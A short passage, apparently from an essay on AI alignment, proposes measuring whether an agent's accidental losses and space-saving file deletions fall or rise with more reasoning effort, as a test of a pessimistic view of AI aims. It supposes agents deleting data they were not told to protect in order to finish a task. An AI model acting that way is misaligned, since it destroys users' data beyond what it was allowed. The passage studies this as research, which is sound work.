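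OpenAI already plots its models' abilities against reasoning effort, and it could plot accidental losses and deletions that save space in the same way. If both became rarer with more effort, more reasoning would be making the agent more considerate, and Ruthenis's pessimism about aim would look misplaced for systems of this kind. If accidents became rarer but deletions that save space became more common, the agent would be getting better at its task at the expense of things it wasn't told to protect.
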